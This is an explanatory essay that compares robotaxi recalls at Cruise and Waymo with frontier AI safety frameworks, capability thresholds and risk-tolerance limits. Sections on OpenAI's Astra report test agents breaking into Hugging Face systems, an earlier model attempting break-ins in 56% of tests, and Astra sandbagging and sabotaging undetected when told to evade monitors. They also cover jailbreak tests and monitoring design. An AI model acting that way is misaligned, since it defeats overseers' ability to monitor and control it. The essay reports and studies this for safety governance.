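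Cruise's cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver by then. At the San Francisco benchmark that Waymo uses, human drivers would have had about two crashes with serious injuries over that distance, so one such crash was no evidence that Cruise's cars were worse than average. In its recall report, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles, which is 3% to 26% of the serious-crash rate of human drivers in San Francisco. A fleet could therefore have a positive risk balance even if this fault were never fixed.

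California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, citing the danger and what it called misrepresentation by the company. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a crash. In 2024 it admitted filing a false report with the federal regulator about the collision. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December, and Cruise never resumed driverless rides.

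The dishonesty did more lasting damage than the software fault, which was fixable, because a regulator that lets a company learn from incidents on public roads has to rely on the company's account of them.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then drove on too early. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. The software already had a rule against blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and an August release changed how it predicted what other road users intended to do. Neither feature was dangerous alone, but with both in place the software could determine that the car was in the school bus's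 way and should move.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. By 17 November, the company had updated all 3,067 affected cars. Police had issued 12 citations, and no car had hit anyone. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at two million miles a week, which implies that the faulty software had driven roughly 18 million miles. Because there were no crashes, none of this affected Waymo's crash statistics.

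The Safety Board decided on a recall in December after considering, among other things, how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Education Week (2026) reported that the Austin school district had used bus cameras to document 23 incidents by late January, including some after the update.

One of the later cases had a different cause, a remote assistant's wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, describes an empty Waymo that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so the Waymo looks no worse than ordinary traffic by that comparison,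 but a school district would hardly accept that standard.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator identified happened after the update. The update therefore didn't end the problem, but it may have reduced it. The faulty release was on the road for about two months before the fix was complete, and almost a year passed between the fix and the new inquiry, so most incidents could fall in the later period even if they had become much rarer. To tell whether the update helped, investigators need the number of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), Waymo says it has received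 no school-bus citations since March. The inquiry has not yet reached a finding.

### Correcting a fleet that is already on the road

Both episodes involved faults that the approval process had missed. Finding such faults after release is tolerable only if the early incidents do limited harm, someone reports them, and the operator can take the cars off the road.

A robotaxi crash rarely kills more than a few people. Suppose a fault causes one death per 10 million miles and the operator takes eight weeks to remove it, about as long as Waymo took from the first known school-bus case to the completed update. At two million miles a week, the expected toll is 1.6 deaths. That is serious harm, but the deaths would come one at a time, and the operator could stop the fleet after the first. Because all the cars run the same software, a fleet five times as large would have an expected toll of eight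 deaths over the same eight weeks, so a larger operator has to remove faults faster to keep the harm the same. If a single event could kill thousands of people, stopping after the first one would not prevent a catastrophe.

Reporting works best for crashes. When a Waymo struck a child near a California school in January 2026, causing minor injuries, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. Illegal manoeuvres that end without contact are easier to miss. NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation after media coverage of one incident, and inferred from the fleet's mileage that there had probably been others. Without cameras on its buses, Austin's school district might have had no count of its own to compare with the company's.

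Robotaxis are easier to withdraw than privately owned cars because the operator owns the fleet and can update it remotely. The operator can also withdraw part of the service. After Waymo's software drove cars into standing water on faster roads, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA.

A software fix was not enough to keep Waymo's cars out of closed freeway lanes. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars because some had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Between 1 October and 9 November, its cars had 11 more incidents in closed lanes. None led to a collision or an injury, but California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto,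 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere.

Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* on 30 November that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars over the closed lanes, and that the remedy for now was to keep them off freeways. A second recall concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand, and Waymo was still working on a fix. Waymo could not use its 95% reduction in serious crashes as a defence in the freeway case, because the benchmark covers only surface streets and the DMV was acting on a danger to road workers that had not yet caused any injuries.

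## How capability thresholds trigger safeguards

California's DMV barred Waymo from freeways before anyone got hurt because the cars had already made visible but harmless mistakes. Developers of frontier AI models may get no such warning. The first time a model helps someone build a biological weapon, thousands of people could die. Developers therefore try to act on what a model can do before anyone uses it to cause harm. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, finds that company policies share features such as thorough capability testing and plans to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready.

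### From a threat model to a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) begins with threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI tracks a capability closely if the risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path to the harm, and testers must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, either immediate or impossible to remedy, and new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021.

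Three areas meet all five criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve AI. Nuclear weapons are on a secondary list for further research, partly because nobody can fully study their development without access to classified information. Even a very dangerous capability can therefore lack a threshold because it is hard to measure.

OpenAI sets two thresholds in each tracked area, High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model with Critical capability creates an unprecedented kind of threat, so OpenAI must have safeguards in place even during development.

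To find out whether a model has reached a capability threshold, OpenAI runs automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a warning sign. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can commission deeper studies, such as laboratory trials. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because someone may later find a better way to use the model.

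GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how test scores become a judgement. The High threshold in biology concerns help for novices who want to create known biological threats. OpenAI assumes that a novice's main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, so it tests whether the model can troubleshoot experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these results:

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
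|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some with images | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

The know-how threshold is the experts' consensus score, and the other three are roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile achieves. Astra exceeded three of the four, but the know-how result depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. On that 60-question test, a score of 63% is 38 correct answers, and counting refusals as correct adds another 16. Astra would have needed to get ten of those 16 right to reach the threshold.

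As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as having High capability in biology, and says further laboratory studies could change that conclusion. The tests support a judgement that the model might give a novice meaningful help, but they don't measure how much more often novices would succeed.

Ruling out a capability has also become harder. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but that reaching this conclusion took more subjective judgement than the company would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

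Once a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI's staff list the ways the harm could happen and match each with safeguards. They then write a Safeguards Report, which is meant to include an assessment of the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stricter conditions. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

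Waymo's Safety Board approves releases in a similar way, but it can compare predicted collision rates with those of human drivers, whereas OpenAI's framework does not define "sufficiently" by a rate or probability.

### Baselines, probabilities and severity in the thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has four main thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by misaligned systems, and one for the automation of research. Google DeepMind calls the thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework "critical capability levels." The table compares phrases from Anthropic's and OpenAI's current texts with one from the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework.

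| Threshold | Key phrase | Baseline | Probability | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | None stated | None | "Catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | The best AI models of 2023 | None | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Anthropic, sabotage | "substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe" | None stated | In words only | Global catastrophe |
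| Anthropic, automated research | "double the rate of progress" | Progress without much help from AI | None | None |
| OpenAI, biology, High | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 | None | Known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" | None stated | None | None |
| Google DeepMind, weapons of mass destruction | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Implied by "additional" | Implied by "expected" | "Severe" |

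A zero-day exploit is an attack through a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

None of these thresholds contains a numerical probability. Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a risk threshold, because expected harm combines probability with severity. But an assessor still has to decide how much additional harm to expect from a model and how much harm counts as severe.

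A fixed baseline keeps small increases in capability from adding up unnoticed. OpenAI measures how much more a model helps a novice than the tools available in 2021 did, so the total includes help that earlier AI models already provided.

When OpenAI decides whether to release a model, its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from models that other companies have already released. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. A similar rule for automated taxis would let a company relax its safety measures if a competitor deployed dangerous cars without comparable safeguards.

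The thresholds for automated research use numbers to describe speed or cost. OpenAI's Critical threshold includes producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Anthropic's models cross its threshold if they can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles, plausibly as a result of automation.

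Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple their computing power and triple the efficiency of their algorithms each year, for a ninefold improvement. At double the rate, the improvement would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

Anthropic clarified this definition in April because readers of the February version couldn't tell whether it referred to the progress of AI or the productivity of researchers. In July, the company decided that a model would not cross the threshold if it made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors slowed research enough to keep the overall pace the same. Its reason was that the threshold is meant to capture the start of accelerating self-improvement. A model could therefore do a large share of the work at an AI company without crossing the threshold under this definition.

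### What Anthropic changed in version 3

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that this version linked each level of capability to safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The promise covered the absolute risk from Anthropic's own models, whatever other companies did.

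Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. To keep its models from helping with known weapons, the company plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, which include classifiers that block dangerous requests and security measures against theft of the model. The industry-wide recommendation is for developers to make a strong argument that their models won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation but doesn't guarantee that it will.

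For automated research, Anthropic's plan differs more from its recommendation. It recommends that developers be able to show that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. It also recommends that they guard against their own employees, up to the chief executive. Its own plan includes ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. Anthropic says of its recommendations as a whole that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

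Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

Critics answer that a firm limit is most useful when competition makes it hard to obey. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME in February that he understood the change but worried that without hard thresholds, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

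The remaining commitments partly support this criticism. Anthropic promises to delay a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, if necessary, when it has either clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model or strong evidence that every competitor with one can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If Anthropic and a careless competitor are equally advanced, neither promise applies, although the combined risk may then be at its highest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to the company at the time.

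Version 3 also made Anthropic's risk assessment more like the one for a driverless taxi. Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report on the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, which vehicle engineers call residual risk. The report must cover each kind of threat and the overall risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

However, the policy does not state a level of residual risk at which Anthropic must stop. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. If their case relies heavily on the risk that competitors' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report. If Anthropic thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, it must say so,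 but it can still proceed if it explains why. By contrast, a manufacturer of automated taxis in the EU would not get approval if it reported too high a residual risk.

Anthropic must commission an outside review if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The trust can also request a review. Reviewers may publish their disagreements but cannot stop a release.

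### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had Critical capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases this judgement on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments. The company tightened security around Astra, began monitoring all the model's work as an agent, and paused internal uses that did not yet meet the new requirements.

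A capability threshold is most useful in a case like this. OpenAI could respond without waiting for an attack, estimating how often one would happen, or even being sure that Astra had crossed the threshold. A limit on actual harm could not have prompted the same response, because Astra was not yet on the market and there were no attacks by its users to count.

A few weeks earlier, agents running one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. The incident forced OpenAI to slow model development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August.

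The company also built a new monitoring system. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff. Staff then have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

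OpenAI's framework required more than this. The company had to halt development of any model with Critical capability until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before any of its models reached that capability. On 18 August, it was still describing the revision as future work.

Some work on Astra continued under the new controls while other work stopped. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large training run it had paused. Whether this complied with the framework depends on whether the controls amounted to a Critical standard, and OpenAI was writing those controls when it already had the model. In a road test, by contrast, the manufacturer must set the pass mark before driving begins.

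### The evidence for the rating

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the first the company had given to any model. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

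Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a second version from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws.

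Experts then directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Against the browser, it built an attack that took control of the computer when someone opened a web page. In the operating system, it found a way for an ordinary user to gain full control within 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside security firm that evaluates AI models, found a similar improvement but less success against the hardest targets. It set Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

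Irregular also tested longer, multi-step attacks. Astra completed nine of ten such tasks at least once, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its average success rate was 59%, an increase of 32 percentage points. The tests ran in isolated environments without public internet access. They provide evidence of what the model can do, but little evidence of how often an outsider could get the public version to do the same against a company defending itself.

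The evidence OpenAI published shows that Astra could break into some hardened systems, while the threshold refers to many. OpenAI made the cautious choice and gave Astra the rating anyway. If the rating was wrong, some customers faced unnecessary restrictions, but waiting for proof could have meant releasing a dangerous model with weaker safeguards.

### Releasing Astra with safeguards

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the rating. Its safeguards had to cover both misuse and misalignment.

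OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added classifiers to catch what the refusals missed, and applied stricter rules to accounts it considered risky. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cybersecurity functions. Other defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

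In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the classifiers stopped nine-tenths of such requests, and failed independently of Astra's refusals, fewer than one in 100 would get past both.

The layers may fail together, though, just as a camera and a radar can both miss ice on a lorry's roof. A prompt that disguises an attack as routine maintenance might fool both the model and the classifier. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers to reduce this problem in biology. Even a reliable figure for both layers would cover only the prompts tested, and attackers can keep trying new ones.

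To guard against misalignment, OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and stops the model if it appears to do something unauthorised. It also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, which gave models very hard tasks and a chance to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of the tests, while Astra never tried. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

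OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. It is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. Monitoring, one of the main safeguards, therefore became less dependable in the model that needed it most. The total risk from misalignment may still have fallen, because OpenAI found Astra better behaved overall.

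OpenAI concluded that the safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. The Critical rating identified which risks to guard against and required stronger protection than before, but it could not measure how much harm to expect, which can change after release while the rating stays the same.

At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for a broader procedure, in which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats a full safety case as a long-term aim, because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

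### xAI's limit and the EU Code of Practice

A few companies have set numerical limits on a model's behaviour. In its August 2025 risk management framework, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, requires a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries before release. Restricted queries are requests for dangerous information, such as help with biological or chemical weapons. It also requires a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

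xAI's limit on restricted queries is a numerical acceptance criterion that is easy to check. By the zero-event bound, 59 refusals in a row would show with 95% confidence that the model answers fewer than one in 20, if the queries are a random sample of those that matter. Checking the EU's indicative limit for vehicles the same way would take 30 million hours without a death, whereas xAI's limit concerns a common event that testers can provoke at will.

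But the limit is a poor measure of harm. If each new wording of a question had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, an attacker would have a better than even chance of getting one within 14 attempts. Whether an answer led to any deaths would depend on what it contained and on the attacker's other resources. The test result also depends on who writes the test, because a model that refuses blunt requests may answer clever ones.

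The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires a more complete procedure but lets developers set the numbers. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit the code and California's law on frontier AI. The framework notes that OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework remains in use and may define catastrophic risk differently.

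Under the code, a developer must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one tier that its model has not yet reached. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must describe the tiers in terms of capabilities, and may add a model's tendencies or estimates of the risk itself. They can use other criteria if tiers don't suit a particular risk.

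The developer must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This decision must include a safety margin for problems such as tests that may have underestimated the model's capabilities or safeguards that may work less well than expected. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must take measures such as strengthening the safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and then assess the risk again.

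The code also requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm, but it can be in words. A developer may call the probability "unlikely" and the impact "high" without saying whether "unlikely" means one chance in ten or one in a million. Unlike the EU rules for driverless vehicles, the code doesn't suggest a figure that an authority could compare with the developer's choice.

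## What tolerance could be set for an AI catastrophe

The EU's code leaves developers to set the maximum risk they will accept. A regulator could set that maximum instead, even if no developer could yet show that its models meet it. The choice of maximum depends on how much harm people will accept, and in return for what benefits.

### Why limit risk as well as capability

Koessler and colleagues think AI developers need risk thresholds because capability thresholds can be set at the wrong level. An ability that worries testers may be harmless in practice, while a limit on deaths or economic damage applies directly to what people want to prevent. A common unit also lets developers compare dangers. If a company's safeguards leave ten expected deaths a year from cyberattacks and 0.1 from biological weapons, more work on cybersecurity would probably save more lives. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge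 that developers could learn this from risk estimates alone, without a threshold.

A threshold adds a commitment to act on the estimate. A company that has paid for an expensive training run has a strong incentive to judge the resulting risk acceptable, which is harder to do if it set a limit beforehand. The limit also lets engineers choose their safeguards, so lawmakers don't have to prescribe measures that may soon be obsolete.

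The main drawback is that estimates of AI risk are unreliable. Developers have few past incidents to draw on, and nobody has all the relevant information. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence about potential attackers and weak points in society's defences. A strict limit would also reward companies for low estimates. To make manipulation harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps of a biological attack, such as acquiring the pathogen and releasing it, so that no single assessor estimates the total risk.

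For now, they recommend that developers use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. The developer chooses a tolerable risk, builds a risk model of how capabilities could lead to harm, and looks for the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit. Suppose the limit for a biological attack that kills 1,000 people is one in 100,000 per year. The estimated risk is one in 500,000 per year if the AI model can only explain textbooks, and four in 100,000 if it can also troubleshoot laboratory work. The developer would then set the capability threshold at laboratory troubleshooting, and an AI model that crosses it would need safeguards that reduce the risk by at least three-quarters.

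Koessler and colleagues don't want this calculation alone to settle the matter. A company could keep a capability threshold that seems too lax if it had good reason to distrust the estimate, or if the capability had large benefits. Exceeding a risk threshold might oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, without automatically stopping a release. This flexibility is sensible while estimates are poor, but it weakens the argument for setting a limit in advance, because a company that can overrule its own limit can still find reasons to release.

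The limit also needs a scope and a time period. For rocket launches, US regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. Similarly, a limit for AI-assisted biological attacks should be stricter than a limit for all AI catastrophes. Koessler and colleagues note that a 12-month period would suit business planning but could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

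### Lower frequencies for larger disasters

Limits on each person's risk of death are a poor guide to how much risk of catastrophe to tolerate. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, sets the upper limit on this risk for members of the public at one in 10,000 per year. A technology with a one-in-10,000 chance per year of killing everyone on Earth would just meet that limit.

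Regulators of hazardous sites therefore also use societal-risk curves, or F–N curves. These show how often per year (F) an accident is likely to kill at least N people. The regulator draws a limit line on the same chart, and a site passes if its curve stays below the line.

HSE specifies one point on such a line. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year. The figure comes from a political decision about an existing hazard at Canvey Island in the Thames, where people live close to industrial installations. Parliament discussed the danger to them, and after improvements to the sites, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

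To extend the limit to larger disasters, a regulator has to choose a slope. With the tolerated frequency F per year and the number of deaths N, the line is

F = (1 ÷ 5,000) × (50 ÷ N)^s,

which has a slope of −s on a chart with logarithmic scales.

| Deaths in one event | Tolerated frequency per year, slope −1 | Tolerated frequency per year, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
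| 100,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1 million | 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 8 billion | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 8 × 10⁻²¹ |

A disaster that kills a million people is 20,000 times as large as one that kills 50. At slope −1, its frequency must be 20,000 times lower, so the two contribute equally to the expected number of deaths. At slope −2, its frequency must be 400 million times lower. A regulator who chooses that slope treats each death in the larger disaster as 20,000 times as bad as a death in the smaller one.

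Accident data can't show whether a steep slope is right. Supporters can argue that a disaster on that scale may also destroy the hospitals, food supplies and governments that survivors need, and that extinction would prevent all future generations. Opponents can reply that losing a relative is no worse for a family because many others died too, and that money spent preventing rare disasters might have saved more people from ordinary accidents.

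Regulators have chosen different slopes. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, assumed a slope of −1. It noted that research had questioned giving extra weight to large accidents, and told inspectors of chemical sites to rely on the expected number of deaths. The Dutch nuclear limit has a slope of −2, according to Koessler and colleagues. It allows an accident with ten deaths once in 100,000 years and one with 100 deaths once in ten million years. Extended to a million deaths, the Dutch line gives a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ per year, which is ten million times stricter than HSE's figure at slope −1. Even for 1,000 deaths, a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found acceptable frequencies ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year.

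HSE warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a stadium, so extending it to AI is a large extrapolation. The criterion also applies to each site separately. If 1,000 sites were exactly at the limit, the country would have an accident with at least 50 deaths every five years on average. An AI regulator would have to decide whether a limit of 10⁻⁸ per year covers one model, one developer or the whole industry. If 100 models shared the limit equally, each could have a risk of only 10⁻¹⁰ per year.

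### Numbers proposed for AI

In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, assumes that people accept a one-in-ten-million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year. Because extinction would be far worse, he puts its acceptable probability between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Shortform's summary of a podcast from the same month gives his limit as less than one in 100 million per year.

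Russell's numbers are lenient by industrial standards. HSE's line at slope −1 allows an annual probability of one in 100 million for a disaster that kills a million people. For one that kills all eight billion, it allows about one in 800 billion, which is 800 to 8,000 times stricter than Russell's range.

Russell also says that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. The same article reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the probability of catastrophic harm to humanity at 25% and Google's Sundar Pichai put it at 10%. Spread evenly over 25 years, these estimates come to about 1.1% and 0.4% per year, or 400,000 to 1.1 million times Russell's looser limit. The comparison is only as reliable as the estimates, which may include catastrophes short of extinction.

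Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three of his students propose that developers calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a very powerful AI escapes human control. They name it after Arthur Compton, a physicist who is said to have supported the first nuclear test in 1945 because a calculation showed that the explosion was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), the paper that introduces the constant, puts Compton's figure at less than three in 100,000 and calls the story apocryphal. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a news report on the paper, puts it at slightly less than one in three million, based on a 1959 interview. The first figure is about 90 times the second, so the story is a weak precedent for any particular tolerance.

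The Compton constant is an estimate of risk, and someone still has to decide what level is acceptable. Tegmark thinks that if several companies calculated it the same way, the results would create political pressure for safety measures. According to PC Gamer, his own estimate for a highly advanced AI is 90%, which would exceed every limit mentioned here.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* also considers repeated risks. If p is the chance of losing control each time developers rely on weaker AI systems to supervise a stronger one, and the occasions are independent, the chance of keeping control through n occasions is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% risk and ten occasions a year, the chance of still being in control after ten years is 37%. To stay within Russell's looser limit with ten occasions a year, the risk on each could be at most one in a billion. Developers could also reduce the total risk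 by relying on such supervision less often.

### What the law counts as a catastrophe

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) summarises the definition as any risk that "could plausibly contribute" to an event that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. According to the same paper, New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks for severe harms, such as automated crime and AI-assisted development of biological weapons, and to report critical safety incidents.

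California and HSE use almost the same number of deaths as a threshold, but only HSE sets a maximum frequency. The definition identifies risks that a developer must assess, but "could plausibly contribute" doesn't set an acceptable probability, such as one in 100 or one in a million.

A single maximum probability for everything above 50 deaths would also work badly, because the category ranges from disasters the size of an airliner crash to human extinction. A limit strict enough for extinction would be almost impossible to meet for an accident with 51 deaths, while a limit of one in 5,000 per year would be far too lax for extinction. A curve avoids this problem by giving each size of disaster its own limit.

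### Marginal risk and its moving baseline

A developer can limit marginal risk instead of total risk. Marginal risk is the risk its model adds compared with a chosen baseline. Ziosi and colleagues compare this approach to GAMAB, the transport rule that a new system must not carry more risk than existing ones. Limiting marginal risk also resembles positive risk balance, which compares automated driving with human driving.

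Both vehicle rules rely on a measurable baseline, the long accident record of human drivers. A robotaxi also replaces some human-driven trips, so it can prevent deaths as well as cause them. For an AI model, the baseline is either a world without the model, which nobody can observe, or the models that rivals already offer. A model that helps a terrorist doesn't usually replace a more dangerous source of help. Unless the model also strengthens society's defences, its marginal risk is zero at best, and the developer has to argue that the added risk is small enough.

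Rivals' models also improve. Suppose each new release adds 10% to the risk of a catastrophe compared with the best model already available. Every developer can describe its own contribution as modest, but after 24 releases the risk is almost ten times as high. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. The human driving record also changes, but a competitor's release of a more dangerous robotaxi doesn't make it worse.

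Koessler and colleagues still prefer marginal risk for dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, because a developer isn't responsible for all cybercrime. They want developers to express this added risk in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from sharks. For new dangers, such as an AI system acting against human control, they see less reason to subtract a baseline. They also warn against including rivals' expected future models in the baseline, because each company could then behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

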